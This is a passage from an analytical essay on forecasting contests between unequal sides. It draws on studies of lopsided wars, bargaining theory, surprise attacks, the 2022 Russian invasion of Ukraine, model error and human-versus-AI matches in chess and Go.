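| Who started the war | Cases | Side with greater net resources won |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger side | 99 | 82 (83%) |
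| The weaker side | 42 | 25 (60%) |

Weaker states won 17 per cent of the wars in which a stronger state attacked them, and 40 per cent of the wars they started. Presumably weaker states seldom attack unless they have some reason to expect success that the GDP figures do not show.

### Wars between very unequal sides

Studies of all wars mix close contests with lopsided ones. In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) studied only lopsided conflicts, about 200 of them between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He included a conflict if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

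Before the halving, the stronger side therefore had at least a tenfold advantage in population multiplied by number of soldiers. A state with 3.2 times the people and 3.2 times the soldiers of its opponent would qualify, so the sample includes wars less unequal than "ten to one" suggests.

The strong side won 71 per cent of these conflicts. Two chess players with those odds would be about 155 Elo points apart, which is less than one level of skill as Jerdee and Newman define it. If a side's chance of winning equalled its share of the combined resources, a side with a tenfold advantage would have won at least 91 per cent of the time.

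The strong side's share of victories also fell over time, from 88 per cent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 80 per cent in the second half, 65 per cent from 1900 to 1949 and 45 per cent from 1950 to 1998. The definition of the gap stayed the same, so something else must have changed. Possible causes include nationalism, the spread of cheap modern weapons, rival superpowers willing to arm either side, and a change in which unequal conflicts led to war.

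Arreguín-Toft explains the results by strategy. He calls an approach direct if it aims at the enemy's armed forces, and indirect if it aims at the enemy's will to fight. When a weak side meets an invading army in open battle, both sides are using a direct approach. The weak side's indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, while the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, the deliberate harming of civilians and prisoners. The strong side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weak side won 63 per cent of the time when the approaches differed.

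If those two figures and the overall 71 per cent describe the same set of wars, the approaches differed in only about one war in eight. That is around 25 wars, so few that the weak side's true rate of success when the approaches differ could be anywhere from about 44 to 82 per cent. A weak side is also more likely to choose guerrilla warfare if it has mountains to hide in, a friendly country across the border and support in the villages, all of which would help it whatever strategy it chose. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same title applies the argument to case studies including Italy's conquest of Ethiopia and the American war in Vietnam. These make the mechanism more believable than the percentages do alone, but the size of the effect is still uncertain.

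### How an army uses what it has

Two armies with the same tanks and the same number of soldiers can fight very differently. Stephen Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that victory in conventional battles depends mainly on what he calls force employment, the way an army uses its troops and weapons. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) summarises his survey of rival theories, which explain victory by numbers, technology or force employment. Biddle found little evidence for even the best-known rules of thumb, such as the rule that an attacker needs three soldiers for every defender.

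According to Biddle, modern firepower destroys troops who move in the open. Since about 1917, successful armies have dealt with this by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while other units fire to keep the enemy under cover, and defending in depth with reserves. These methods take a lot of training, and an army that has mastered them gains much more from larger numbers or better technology than one that has not.

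One of Biddle's cases is Operation Goodwood in Normandy in July 1944. Three British armoured divisions attacked with many more tanks than the Germans, after a huge bombardment from the air. The German defence was deep and well hidden, and the attack stalled after about seven miles, with hundreds of tanks lost or damaged. In the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, American forces destroyed Iraqi units with very few losses. Biddle attributes this to American technology combined with serious Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions and a lack of warning posts, and argues that neither alone would have produced such a one-sided result.

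This explanation may well be right for battles, but it is hard to use in a forecast. Analysts can count tanks from a satellite photograph, but they often can't tell how well the crews fight until there is a war. According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle himself says that predictions based on force employment have a poor record. An analyst who waits for the first battles and then explains the result by skill makes the mistake of calling the winner more capable because it won.

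Wealth may partly stand in for military skill as a predictor, because it can be measured in advance. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports Beckley's earlier finding that democracy and Western culture no longer explain differences in military power once one compares countries with similar GDP per person. If rich countries train and organise better, GDP per person would capture some of the skill that Biddle describes, which might be why net resources predict the results of wars better than GDP does. The Wilson Quarterly notes that the American defeat in Vietnam is the obvious counterexample.

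### Unequal stakes

As Kitchen remarks, few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, yet it failed to achieve its aims. Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) explained such defeats by the difference in what the two sides had at stake. The guerrillas could not invade the United States, so Americans could argue about whether the war was worth fighting. The guerrillas were fighting over who would rule their country, and they were willing to go on for as long as it took.

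About 58,000 Americans died in the Vietnam War, or 0.03 per cent of the population. The Vietnamese government later put the deaths among its own fighters at 1.1 million, out of roughly 40 million people in the whole country, which is proportionally nearly a hundred times the American loss. The United States had the resources to continue, but Congress and the public were no longer willing to use them.

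In a contest like this, the resources each side will commit are a better basis for a forecast than its total resources. If one side has ten times the other's resources but will commit only a tenth of them, while the other commits everything, the two commit equal amounts. The weaker side also has an easier task, since it only has to avoid defeat until its opponent gives up.

In *Resolve, Capabilities, and the Outcomes of Interstate Disputes* (1983), Zeev Maoz compared resolve and capabilities as explanations for the outcomes of disputes from 1816 to 1976, and concluded that resolve explained them better. Resolve is difficult to observe, and willingness to start a dispute is an imperfect sign of it, because a state may also start a dispute when it expects an easy win. The high success rate of attackers in Beckley's data could therefore reflect either their resolve or their expectation of an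 easy win.

Researchers can record what leaders believed to be at stake before knowing the result. In *Revenge of the Experts*, Rao (2026) gives figures from the International Crisis Behavior project, which covers crises since the First World War. After 1945, crises in which leaders saw a threat to their state's existence led to serious clashes or full-scale war 69 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when the stakes were lower. So high stakes make states more willing to fight, but these figures do not show whether those states are also more likely to win.

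### Distance and outside help

A state can rarely use all its power far from home, because some of it goes into transporting, basing and supplying troops. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) argues that researchers misjudge relative power when they leave out this loss of strength over distance. Suppose a state loses 20 per cent of its remaining power with each 1,000 kilometres. If it starts with a tenfold advantage and fights 8,000 kilometres away, its advantage at the front is 1.7 to 1 (10 × 0.8^8).

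When Russia lost to Japan in 1905, most of its army was far from the fighting, at the other end of a single railway across Siberia. *The Deficiency of Disparity* (Steinback and Childs, 2023) groups that war with the recent wars in Afghanistan and Ukraine as cases where particular military and political circumstances let a weaker power win or force a stalemate.

A capability ratio that covers only the two main opponents in a war leaves out help from allies, which can change the balance. North Vietnam received weapons from the Soviet Union and China, and the Afghan fighters who opposed the Soviet army in the 1980s received theirs largely from the United States.

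Adding the allies' full resources to the weaker side's total would overstate its strength. *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarises research by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, published in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025. They treat each coalition member's effort as a choice. A member that expects its partners to do the fighting has a reason to hold back, so a coalition is usually weaker than the sum of its members. They also estimate how effectively each country turns resources into military power, and find that its population and economy matter most and its type of government less. On their estimates, earlier American entry into the major wars of the twentieth century could plausibly have changed the results, even though America's allies would then have done less.

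### The wars that nobody fights

Most effects of power may never appear in war statistics, because when both sides know who would win, the weaker one can avoid defeat by giving way before a war starts. Only 17 per cent of the post-1945 crises in Rao's figures reached full-scale war, and the data set includes only crises in which leaders saw a serious threat and a real possibility of fighting.

*A Quantitative Bargaining Theory of War* (Kenkel and Ramsay, 2016) sets out the standard reasoning as a short game. Side A proposes how to divide whatever is in dispute. If side B accepts, there is no war. If B refuses, they fight, both suffer losses, and the winner takes everything. Suppose that B has a 10 per cent chance of winning and that fighting would cause it losses worth 5 per cent of what is in dispute. War is then worth 5 per cent to B, so B should accept any offer above that, and A can keep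 almost 95 per cent without fighting.

A large gap in power does not by itself lead to war. In a model by Powell (1996), the danger of war depends on the mismatch between how the states currently divide the benefits and what each could expect to get by force. A powerful state that already has most of what it wants has little reason to fight. Carroll and Kenkel found support for this when they repeated a 2008 study with their new score. Conflict was always most likely where the state with the smaller share of the benefits had most of the power, contrary to the study's original conclusions.

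War records understate the advantage of material strength when weaker sides give way without fighting. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes. In half of them the stronger side has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war, and in the other half it has a 55 per cent chance. If every dispute led to war, the stronger side would win 75 per cent of the wars. If the weaker side instead gave way in nine out of ten of the lopsided disputes, and all the others led to war, the stronger side would win about 59 per cent of the wars, even though its chances in each kind of war had not changed. Counting only the wars would leave out the 450 disputes in which the stronger side got its way without fighting.

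The lopsided wars that do take place are probably also unusual. A weak state that refuses to give way may know of an ally, a new weapon or a determination to resist that its opponent has overlooked. It may also have misjudged its chances, or its opponent may be demanding something no government could give up and survive. Arreguín-Toft's 71 per cent therefore applies to unequal opponents who chose to fight. The stronger side's chance of winning should be higher in a war between two unequal states picked at random.

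The same effect appears with threats. The blog Duck of Minerva discusses research in which more powerful states' threats were no more successful than those of weaker states. Bargaining models predict this because a strong state can demand more. For example, a state that could win 80 per cent of a disputed territory by force might demand 85 per cent, while one that could win 20 per cent might demand 25. Their opponents might refuse equally often, but the first state gets far more when its threat works.

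It is hard to say how large this effect is in practice. In *The Balance of Power and War*, pairs of states with a larger imbalance of power are less likely to fight, as the argument requires, but the difference is negligible. A second analysis in the same chapter finds that a state is more likely to start a conflict the more powerful it is relative to its opponent. The chapter treats the two results as contradictory and acknowledges that it cannot explain them. *War Is in the Error Term* gives a reason not to expect clear results. If leaders could predict a war's outcome well, they would settle instead of fighting. Which disputes turn into wars therefore depends largely on facts that observers cannot see, so the outbreak of war will look partly random to them.

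### The forecast of a quick Russian victory in Ukraine

In February 2022 many Western officials and analysts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine within days or weeks. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops reached the outskirts of the city, but by early April they had withdrawn from northern Ukraine.

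The usual measures agreed that Russia was far stronger. These are approximate figures for the eve of the invasion.

| Measure | Russia's advantage |
|---|---|
| Population | 3.5 to 1 |
| Active armed forces | 4.5 to 1 |
| GDP | 9 to 1 |
| Net resources (GDP × GDP per person) | more than 20 to 1 |
| Russian invasion force against Ukraine's active forces | about 1 to 1 |

Across many wars, net resources predict the winner better than GDP does, but they did worse here because they made Russia's advantage look even larger. Arreguín-Toft's method, which halves the ratio of population times armed forces, gave Russia an advantage of nearly eight to one, well above his threshold. But strong sides had won only 45 per cent of such conflicts since 1950, and many of those victories were not quick, so his record would have given an analyst little reason for confidence. The last row of the table should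 also have been a warning, because Russia sent about as many soldiers as Ukraine already had under arms, into the largest country entirely within Europe.

In *The Russia-Ukraine War: A Study in Analytic Failure* (2024), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien examine what specialists on the Russian armed forces had written before the war. They conclude that the specialists paid close attention to Russia's new equipment and reformed doctrine, took too much of it at face value, and said little about Ukraine's army or its people's willingness to fight. They argue that this mistake strengthened the case against sending heavy weapons to Ukraine, which was expected to lose anyway.

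In fairness to the specialists, they were judging what the Russian army could do with a sensible plan, and the actual plan assumed that Ukraine would hardly resist. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues (2022), in *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, estimate that Russia achieved a local superiority of 12 to 1 north of Kyiv, largely by misleading Ukraine about where the main attack would come. Russia then wasted much of that advantage, partly because the secrecy had also kept its own troops from preparing. If the Ukrainian government had fled, or if Russia had kept an airfield near Kyiv, the forecast might have come true.

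The reply is a better defence of predicting a quick Russian victory than of being confident in it. Secretive planning and officers' fear of reporting bad news are lasting features of an army, so a good assessment of its strength should include them. But nobody could have been sure beforehand how much damage they would do, and giving Russia a 65 per cent chance of taking Kyiv quickly would have been reasonable. Giving it 95 per cent meant ignoring both the history of unequal wars and the possibility that the Russian army was worse than it looked.

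### A wrong estimate or a real upset

Russia's failure to take Kyiv may have been a real upset, or the gap between the two sides may have been much smaller than the forecasters thought. Misjudged gaps explain some apparent upsets in fencing, which disappeared when Asztalos and colleagues used a better ranking.

A single result can still be strong evidence about which explanation is more likely. When a confident forecast fails, it is usually a sign that the forecaster misjudged one of the sides. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the Russian army is as good as it looks, in which case it has a 95 per cent chance of winning quickly. The analyst gives a 20 per cent chance that the army is much worse, in which case its chance of a quick win is only 20 per cent. The overall forecast is an 80 per cent chance of a quick win (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the army then fails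 to win quickly, the chance that it is much worse than it looked rises from 20 to 80 per cent.

If a side loses unexpectedly through bad luck, it should later perform as expected, but if its strength was overestimated, it should keep underperforming. In the autumn of 2022, Ukraine recaptured most of the Kharkiv region in a few weeks, and Russia abandoned the city of Kherson. These defeats happened on different fronts and had different immediate causes, so bad luck around Kyiv is unlikely to explain them all.

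An army's capability changes during a war, so evidence from the first year goes out of date. The Russian army learned from its failures and built deep defensive lines in southern Ukraine. A Ukrainian offensive in the summer of 2023, which many Western supporters had expected to reach the Sea of Azov, advanced only a few miles against these defenses.

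## What surprise can do to a forecast

Three kinds of surprise affect a capability-based forecast differently. The first is a common objection to such forecasts, that the weaker side might do something nobody expects. The second is that stronger sides do unexpected things too. The third is that the result sometimes surprises the forecaster even though none of the moves did.

An unexpected move by the stronger side usually supports the forecast, because Vinge's principle leads us to expect such moves from a much better player. It doesn't if the move is a mistake, as when KataGo gave up two stones for nothing.

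An unexpected move by the weaker side can make the forecast wrong, because the forecast depends on both sides performing roughly as they did in the contests used to measure them. But a surprising result may show only that the forecaster misjudged the gap. For example, a junior chess player whose rating is too low may beat a master by playing ordinary good moves.

### How much surprise adds in battle

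Armies have long used surprise to make up for a lack of strength. Trevor Dupuy, an American army officer and military historian, tried to measure its value. He reasoned that surprise makes the attacker more mobile and less vulnerable, and the defender more vulnerable, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017). The institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016) reports his estimate that complete surprise multiplies an attacker's combat power by about 2.24 and minor surprise by 1.10. The effect lasts three days and declines by a third each day.

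The table applies his figure for complete surprise to two weaker attackers, on the assumption that the bonus shrinks by a third of its original size each day. A number above 1 means the attacker is temporarily stronger.

| Day | Multiplier | Attacker with half the defender's power | Attacker with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.12 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
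| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

By these figures, surprise makes up for a twofold disadvantage in strength for one day, but never comes close to making up for a tenfold one. The figures are rough, because Dupuy set them by judging how far real battles had departed from his model's calculations and never checked them against his data. His multipliers could therefore include the effects of anything else the surprised armies did badly.

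Surprise can also do more than multiply an attacker's strength. In *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, the intelligence scholar James Wirtz (2024) builds on Handel's studies of surprise attacks and intelligence failures. He distinguishes an attack that hampers the defender's response from one that meets no response at all. If no defender is present, the ratio of strengths doesn't matter, and the attacker's main problems are transport and timing.

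The hijackings of 11 September 2001 show the difference surprise can make. In his lecture *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz points out that each aircraft had too few hijackers to keep control against determined passengers. The hijackers succeeded on three aircraft, but passengers on the fourth learned by telephone what was probably going to happen to them and stopped them from completing the mission. The hijackers could not simply have brought more people, because a larger group would have been easier to detect.

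### Why warnings so often fail

Judging from history, a strong side can be surprised even when it has good intelligence. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts argues that the victims usually had warnings but that their political leaders did not believe them.

Handel argues that the gap in strength itself makes the warnings hard to believe. A weaker side is drawn to surprise because it can't achieve its aims against an alert opponent. The stronger side knows this too, so a plan that depends on surprise looks absurdly risky to it. It therefore doesn't prepare, which makes the plan less risky. This effect has limits, since some plans would fail even against an unprepared enemy, but it can allow a correct estimate of the balance of forces to help bring about a disaster.

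Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 fits this account closely. Wirtz cites reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained the plan at least a year earlier, and that officers dismissed it as beyond Hamas's ability. Days before the attack, they judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier in at most a few places. About 4,000 attackers then crossed it in around 30 places, on a holiday when the units guarding the border were at half strength. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

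Wirtz thinks the officers estimated the military balance accurately but wrongly assumed that Hamas would have to fight through an alert army to reach civilians. The forecast that Israel would win a war against Hamas did not cover what Hamas could do in the hours before the Israeli army arrived.

In *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, published in 2024 by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, the war historian Azar Gat lists 13 twentieth-century attempts to open a war with a surprise attack and says that all of them caught the defender unprepared. Even if the list is complete, 13 successes in 13 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75 per cent. Attackers can also wait until the defender relaxes, or call off the attack if the defender does not. Gat considers this objection but still finds the record astonishing. The record is good evidence that an attacker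 who decides to go ahead will probably achieve surprise. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was a later exception, because the American government publicly warned of it beforehand.

It is often reasonable to predict that no attack will come, even after a warning. Gat quotes the head of Israeli military intelligence in 1973, who compared a parrot that predicts war every day with one that always predicts peace and is right for thousands of days. Suppose an attack comes on one day in 3,000, and an alarming sign appears before 90 per cent of attacks but also on 1 per cent of ordinary days. When the sign appears, the chance of an attack is still only about 3 per cent. An analyst who predicts no attack will usually be right, but a 3 per cent chance of invasion is a good reason to take precautions, such as moving some tanks.

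A stronger side can limit the damage from surprise without predicting the attack, if it prepares for what an opponent could do. In October 1973, Israel's intelligence service did not expect war, but the army increased the number of tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 because of the Syrian forces across the line. Gat credits this reinforcement, together with a reserve brigade moved closer to the front earlier that year, with saving the Golan when Syria attacked.

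### Opening battles and whole wars

A successful surprise attack does not always lead to victory. The table sorts Gat's 13 cases by how the war ended for the attacker. The sorting is a rough historical judgement, and some of the mixed cases could reasonably go in another category.

| Result for the attacker | Surprise attacks |
|---|---|
| Clear success | Japan on Russia (1904), China on India (1962), Israel on Egypt (1967), Soviet Union on Czechoslovakia (1968) |
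| Mixed result or stalemate | North Korea on South Korea (1950), China on UN forces in Korea (1950), Israel on Egypt (1956), Egypt and Syria on Israel (1973), Iraq on Iran (1980) |
| Defeat | Germany on the Soviet Union (1941), Japan on the United States (1941), Argentina on the Falkland Islands (1982), Iraq on Kuwait (1990) |

Four clear successes are far fewer than 13, and two of the four were by China and the Soviet Union, which were stronger than their opponents anyway. Japan defeated a larger power in 1905, but only after a year and a half of fighting, so its opening attack can't have been the only reason it won.

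*Backfire* (Helfstein, 2011) compares surprise attacks from 1950 to 1990 and reaches a similar conclusion. The attackers usually caught their opponents unprepared but rarely achieved their wider aims. The attacks did not deter the victims from fighting back, and the wars that followed were no less deadly.

These records are consistent with surprise helping weaker sides. If Handel is right about who relies on surprise, many of the attackers would probably have lost without it. An attacker whose chance of winning rises from 5 to 25 per cent because of surprise has gained a great deal, but will still lose three times out of four. Measuring the gain would require knowing how the same wars would have gone without surprise.

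Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 is the best-known example of a gain that faded. According to Wirtz, the first wave apparently suffered few losses. By the time the second wave left, about two hours later, the Japanese had lost 29 aircraft, even though the first wave had damaged the defences. Six months later, Japan tried to ambush the American fleet near Midway, but American intelligence had discovered the plan, and Japan suffered a heavy defeat. The Pearl Harbor attack had also left American factories and shipyards untouched, so the United States could replace its losses many times over.

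In Israel's surprise attack on Egypt in June 1967, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground within hours, and the Egyptian army in the Sinai desert then had to fight without air cover. The war ended in six days, before Egypt could rebuild what it had lost. Surprise may have affected how quickly Israel won more than whether it won, because American intelligence had already expected an Israeli victory before the attack.

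Surprise is therefore most likely to decide a war if the first blow destroys what the other side needs to recover, or if the war ends before recovery is possible. Attackers tend to expect this too readily. An article on War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, notes that they often believe in a knock-out first blow, and that in 1941 Germany planned to destroy the Soviet army and win within a few months. The Soviet Union survived the first months and had almost four years to use its greater resources.

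Stronger sides can also use surprise. The Soviet Union disguised its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia as a military exercise, and Iraq caught a far weaker Kuwait unprepared. Handel wrote that the strong have no reason to resort to surprise, but Wirtz narrows this to the more defensible claim that they are less likely to stake everything on it. A forecaster who allows for surprise by the underdog should also allow for it by the favourite.

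### When to use a surprise

Many surprises work only a few times, because using one shows the opponent how it was done. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked when a side should risk revealing a means of surprise and when it should save it for something more important. He treated cracked codes, double agents, spies and new weapons as versions of the same problem.

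Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted and extended the model for secret ways into an opponent's computers. The stakes vary from year to year, and the owner knows today's stakes but not next year's. The best policy is to choose a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. The value of the resource is then

V = p × G / [(1 − wP) + p × w × (P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G is the average stake when they do. Persistence (P) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if its owner saves it, and stealth (S) is the same chance if the owner uses it. The discount rate w, which Axelrod and Iliev set at 0.9, makes a gain next year worth 90 per cent of the same gain today.

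Suppose a surprise works only once, so S is zero, and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year its owner saves it. If the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, the owner should wait for at least a 4. If the possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for 16 or 32. But if the surprise has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving the year, the owner should use it at once, even when little is at stake.

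A record of minor contests can therefore mislead someone forecasting a major one. Chess players save new opening ideas for important games, and a forecaster who has seen two states only in small border clashes may not have seen what either can do at its best. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large.

Either side could be saving a surprise, though. At Midway the Americans had broken Japanese codes, and they risked revealing this because the battle mattered so much. The model explains why surprises tend to come when the stakes are high, but it doesn't imply that the weaker side has more of them.

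Axelrod also suggests that better technology for observing an opponent may increase the potential for deception. The more an observer trusts a source, the more useful that source becomes to anyone who can feed it false information. Before its October 2023 attack, for example, Hamas used telephone lines it knew Israel was monitoring to talk about not renewing hostilities, and shared its real plans only through couriers and secure lines.

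### The chance that the forecast itself is wrong

A forecaster can allow for luck and surprise attacks and still reason badly. Model error is the chance that the reasoning behind a forecast is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) studied this problem in *Probing the Improbable*, looking at estimates of very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They point out that when a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that figure is the chance of disaster only if the report's argument is sound.

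Applied to a contest, their formula is

P(upset) = P(upset | model right) × P(right) + P(upset | model wrong) × P(wrong)

The vertical line means "given that". Suppose that a model gives the underdog one chance in a million, that the model has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the underdog would win 30 per cent of the time if it were wrong. Then

P(upset) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.01 ≈ 0.003

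The underdog's chance of winning is about 0.3 per cent, roughly 3,000 times the model's figure. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so making the model's estimate more precise would hardly change the answer. If the underdog does win, the probability that the model was wrong rises from 1 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

The favourite still wins 99.7 per cent of the time. Whether the correction matters depends on what someone plans to do with the forecast. Someone who only wants to pick the winner can ignore it. But a bookmaker who relied on the model and offered odds of 10,000 to 1 against the underdog would pay out far too much if the underdog won, since the fair odds are about 330 to 1. The correction also matters to a favourite that could not survive a single defeat.

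Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a theory, a model and calculations, each of which can fail. In a rating forecast, the theory might be that one number is enough to describe a player's strength, an assumption that failed when KataGo played an attacker trained against it. The model might be the Elo curve, which could be wrong at very large gaps. The calculations might use ratings that are out of date. If the theory and the model each had a 1 per cent chance of being inadequate, and the ratings a 2 per cent chance of being badly wrong, the forecast would have about a 4 per cent chance of having at least one of these faults.

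Some evidence suggests that 1 per cent is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred scientific papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat such rates as a lower bound on the rate of serious errors, since papers can contain such errors without being retracted. Predicting a war involves much vaguer theories than most of science, and nobody can repeat the war to check the prediction.

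A second argument can reduce the chance of error if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose two independent arguments each imply that the underdog has one chance in a million, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Both are wrong only once in 10,000 cases, which lowers the underdog's overall chance from 0.3 per cent to about 0.003 per cent. But independence is hard to achieve. Several measures of material strength can agree because they all leave out how well an army fights, as they did for Russia in 2022.

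Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flawed model could just as easily overstate the underdog's chances as understate them. But they argue that this makes little difference when the estimate is already extremely low, because a chance of one in a million can rise a great deal but can't fall by much. Allowing for model error changes moderate forecasts only slightly. If a model gives the stronger side a 71 per cent chance, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is useless and the contest is even, the overall chance is still 69 per cent.

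The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the underdog's chance of winning if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues call this the hardest part of their equation to estimate, and the 30 per cent in the example is only an assumption. If it were 3 per cent, the overall chance of an upset would fall to 0.03 per cent. The calculation is most useful for showing that a figure like one in a million needs far more support than a single good argument.

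### What it would take to reverse the forecast

To make the underdog the favourite, model error has to raise its chance of winning above one half. If u is its chance when the model is right and v its chance when the model is wrong, and v is greater than one half, this requires

P(wrong) > (0.5 − u) / (v − u)

When u is tiny, the right-hand side is almost exactly 0.5/v.

| Underdog's chance if the model is wrong | Chance of model error needed to reverse the forecast |
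|---|---|
| 100% | more than 50% |
| 90% | more than 56% |
| 75% | more than 67% |
| 60% | more than 83% |
| 50% or less | impossible |

In the example with a 30 per cent chance, even a forecaster who was certain that the model was wrong would expect the favourite to win 70 per cent of the time, so no amount of doubt about the model can reverse the forecast. Predicting that the underdog will win requires believing both that the model is probably wrong and that, if it is, the underdog will probably win.

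General uncertainty about the future is a reason to move a forecast towards even odds, but it can't justify favoring the weaker side. That takes specific evidence, such as the trained attacker's record against KataGo.

### Whether unknowns favour the weaker side

Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that being wrong about a difficult project rarely makes it easier. If an engineer misunderstands how rockets work, the first one is unlikely to fly perfectly on half the fuel. It is more likely to explode for a reason the engineer had not considered. People who distrust confident forecasts often assume nearly the opposite, that unknown factors help the underdog.

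Several of the errors that Ord and colleagues describe fit Yudkowsky's claim. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones, and an Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 because of leftover code. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers overlooked a reaction, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The error made the bomb more powerful, but it also spread fallout over inhabited islands and a fishing boat. These examples come from a discussion of failures, so they don't show how often errors are harmless or helpful. Harmful errors are more common, though, because something like a rocket launch works only if many things go right, and an unexpected change is much more likely to break one of them than to fix a problem nobody knew about.

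Unknowns raise the underdog's chance only if it would do better with the model wrong than with the model right. Suppose that a weaker side has a complicated plan and estimates that it has a 20 per cent chance of success if it has understood the situation correctly, but only a 5 per cent chance if it hasn't. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it has misunderstood, its overall chance of success falls from 20 per cent to 15.5 per cent.

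Suppose instead that the original estimate is one in a million, and that there is a 1 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If it is wrong, the underdog would still have only one chance in a thousand, because winning would still be very hard. Allowing for this possibility raises the underdog's overall chance to about 11 in a million, which is 11 times the original estimate but still negligible.

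Yudkowsky's claim can also count against the stronger side, which may have the harder project, as an invader often does. Germany misjudged the Soviet Union in 1941, and this made its own plan harder to carry out. In 2023, Hamas was the weaker side and had the more fragile plan. It wanted to seize territory all the way to the West Bank, but its attack stopped about halfway there, probably because of weak transport and logistics, as Wirtz suggests.

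Unknowns help a weaker side most if it has several independent ways to win and the favourite depends on many things going right. They help least if the weaker side needs a long plan to work on the first attempt. An unknown weakness in the favourite, like KataGo's blind spot, is also of little use until someone finds it.

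## What contests between people and AI systems have shown

In March 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol played AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, in Seoul. They played five games with no handicap, and each player had two hours per game. Lee found a weakness in AlphaGo in the middle of one game, but AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

Lee won the fourth game with move 78, a stone wedged between AlphaGo's in the centre of the board. The program had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000, and it responded badly. According to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, its estimated chance of winning stayed near 70 per cent until around move 87. Later analysis suggested that a correct response would have refuted the wedge. KataGo's estimates also stayed high while its position collapsed, but Lee had no practice games in which to look for such a flaw,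 and he lost the fifth game.

AlphaGo had played a surprising move of its own in the second game, which it won. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that move 37 broke a rule players learn as children. Go players were so shocked that they thought the operator might have made a mistake.

Many professionals had expected Lee to win the match easily. They had studied the games from October 2015 in which AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and judged correctly that Lee was stronger than that version. But AlphaGo kept improving in the five months before it played Lee. DeepMind later put the gain at about 600 rating points, enough for the version that played Lee to score 97 per cent against the version that played Fan Hui.

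Around the new year of 2017, a stronger version called AlphaGo Master played 60 fast games online against leading professionals and won them all. That record is good evidence that its true win rate in fast games was above 95 per cent. In May 2017, it also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in games where each side had three hours.

In all of these contests, both sides played by the same rules from the same starting position, but they had different amounts of computing power, and a program doesn't get tired.

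### How long the result stayed uncertain

In chess, people and machines traded wins for years. Deep Blue won a game against Kasparov in February 1996 but lost the match 4–2, and an improved version won the 1997 rematch by one point. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as world champion, drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002. He lost 4–2 to a later version in 2006, after overlooking a checkmate in one move.

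| Event | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| First machine win over a grandmaster or professional | November 1988 | October 2015 |
| First machine win over one of the very best players | February 1996 | March 2016 |
| Last well-known human win over a leading program | November 2005 | March 2017 |

Counting from a program's first win over one of the very best players, the outcome stayed uncertain for almost ten years in chess and about one year in Go. The Go figure includes the Japanese program DeepZenGo, which lost to two professionals in March 2017. For AlphaGo alone, the period was four days, from Lee's first loss to his win, after which nobody is known to have beaten it in an official game. The table leaves out wins that used the cyclic trap, which came years later.

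The periods probably differ so much because their length depends more on how fast the program improves than on the game. Suppose a contest is uncertain while the human's expected score is between 10 and 90 per cent. Under the Elo formula, the program then has to climb from 382 points below the human to 382 points above, or about 760 points. A program that gains 75 points a year needs ten years for this. AlphaGo, which gained 600 points in five months, needed about six months.

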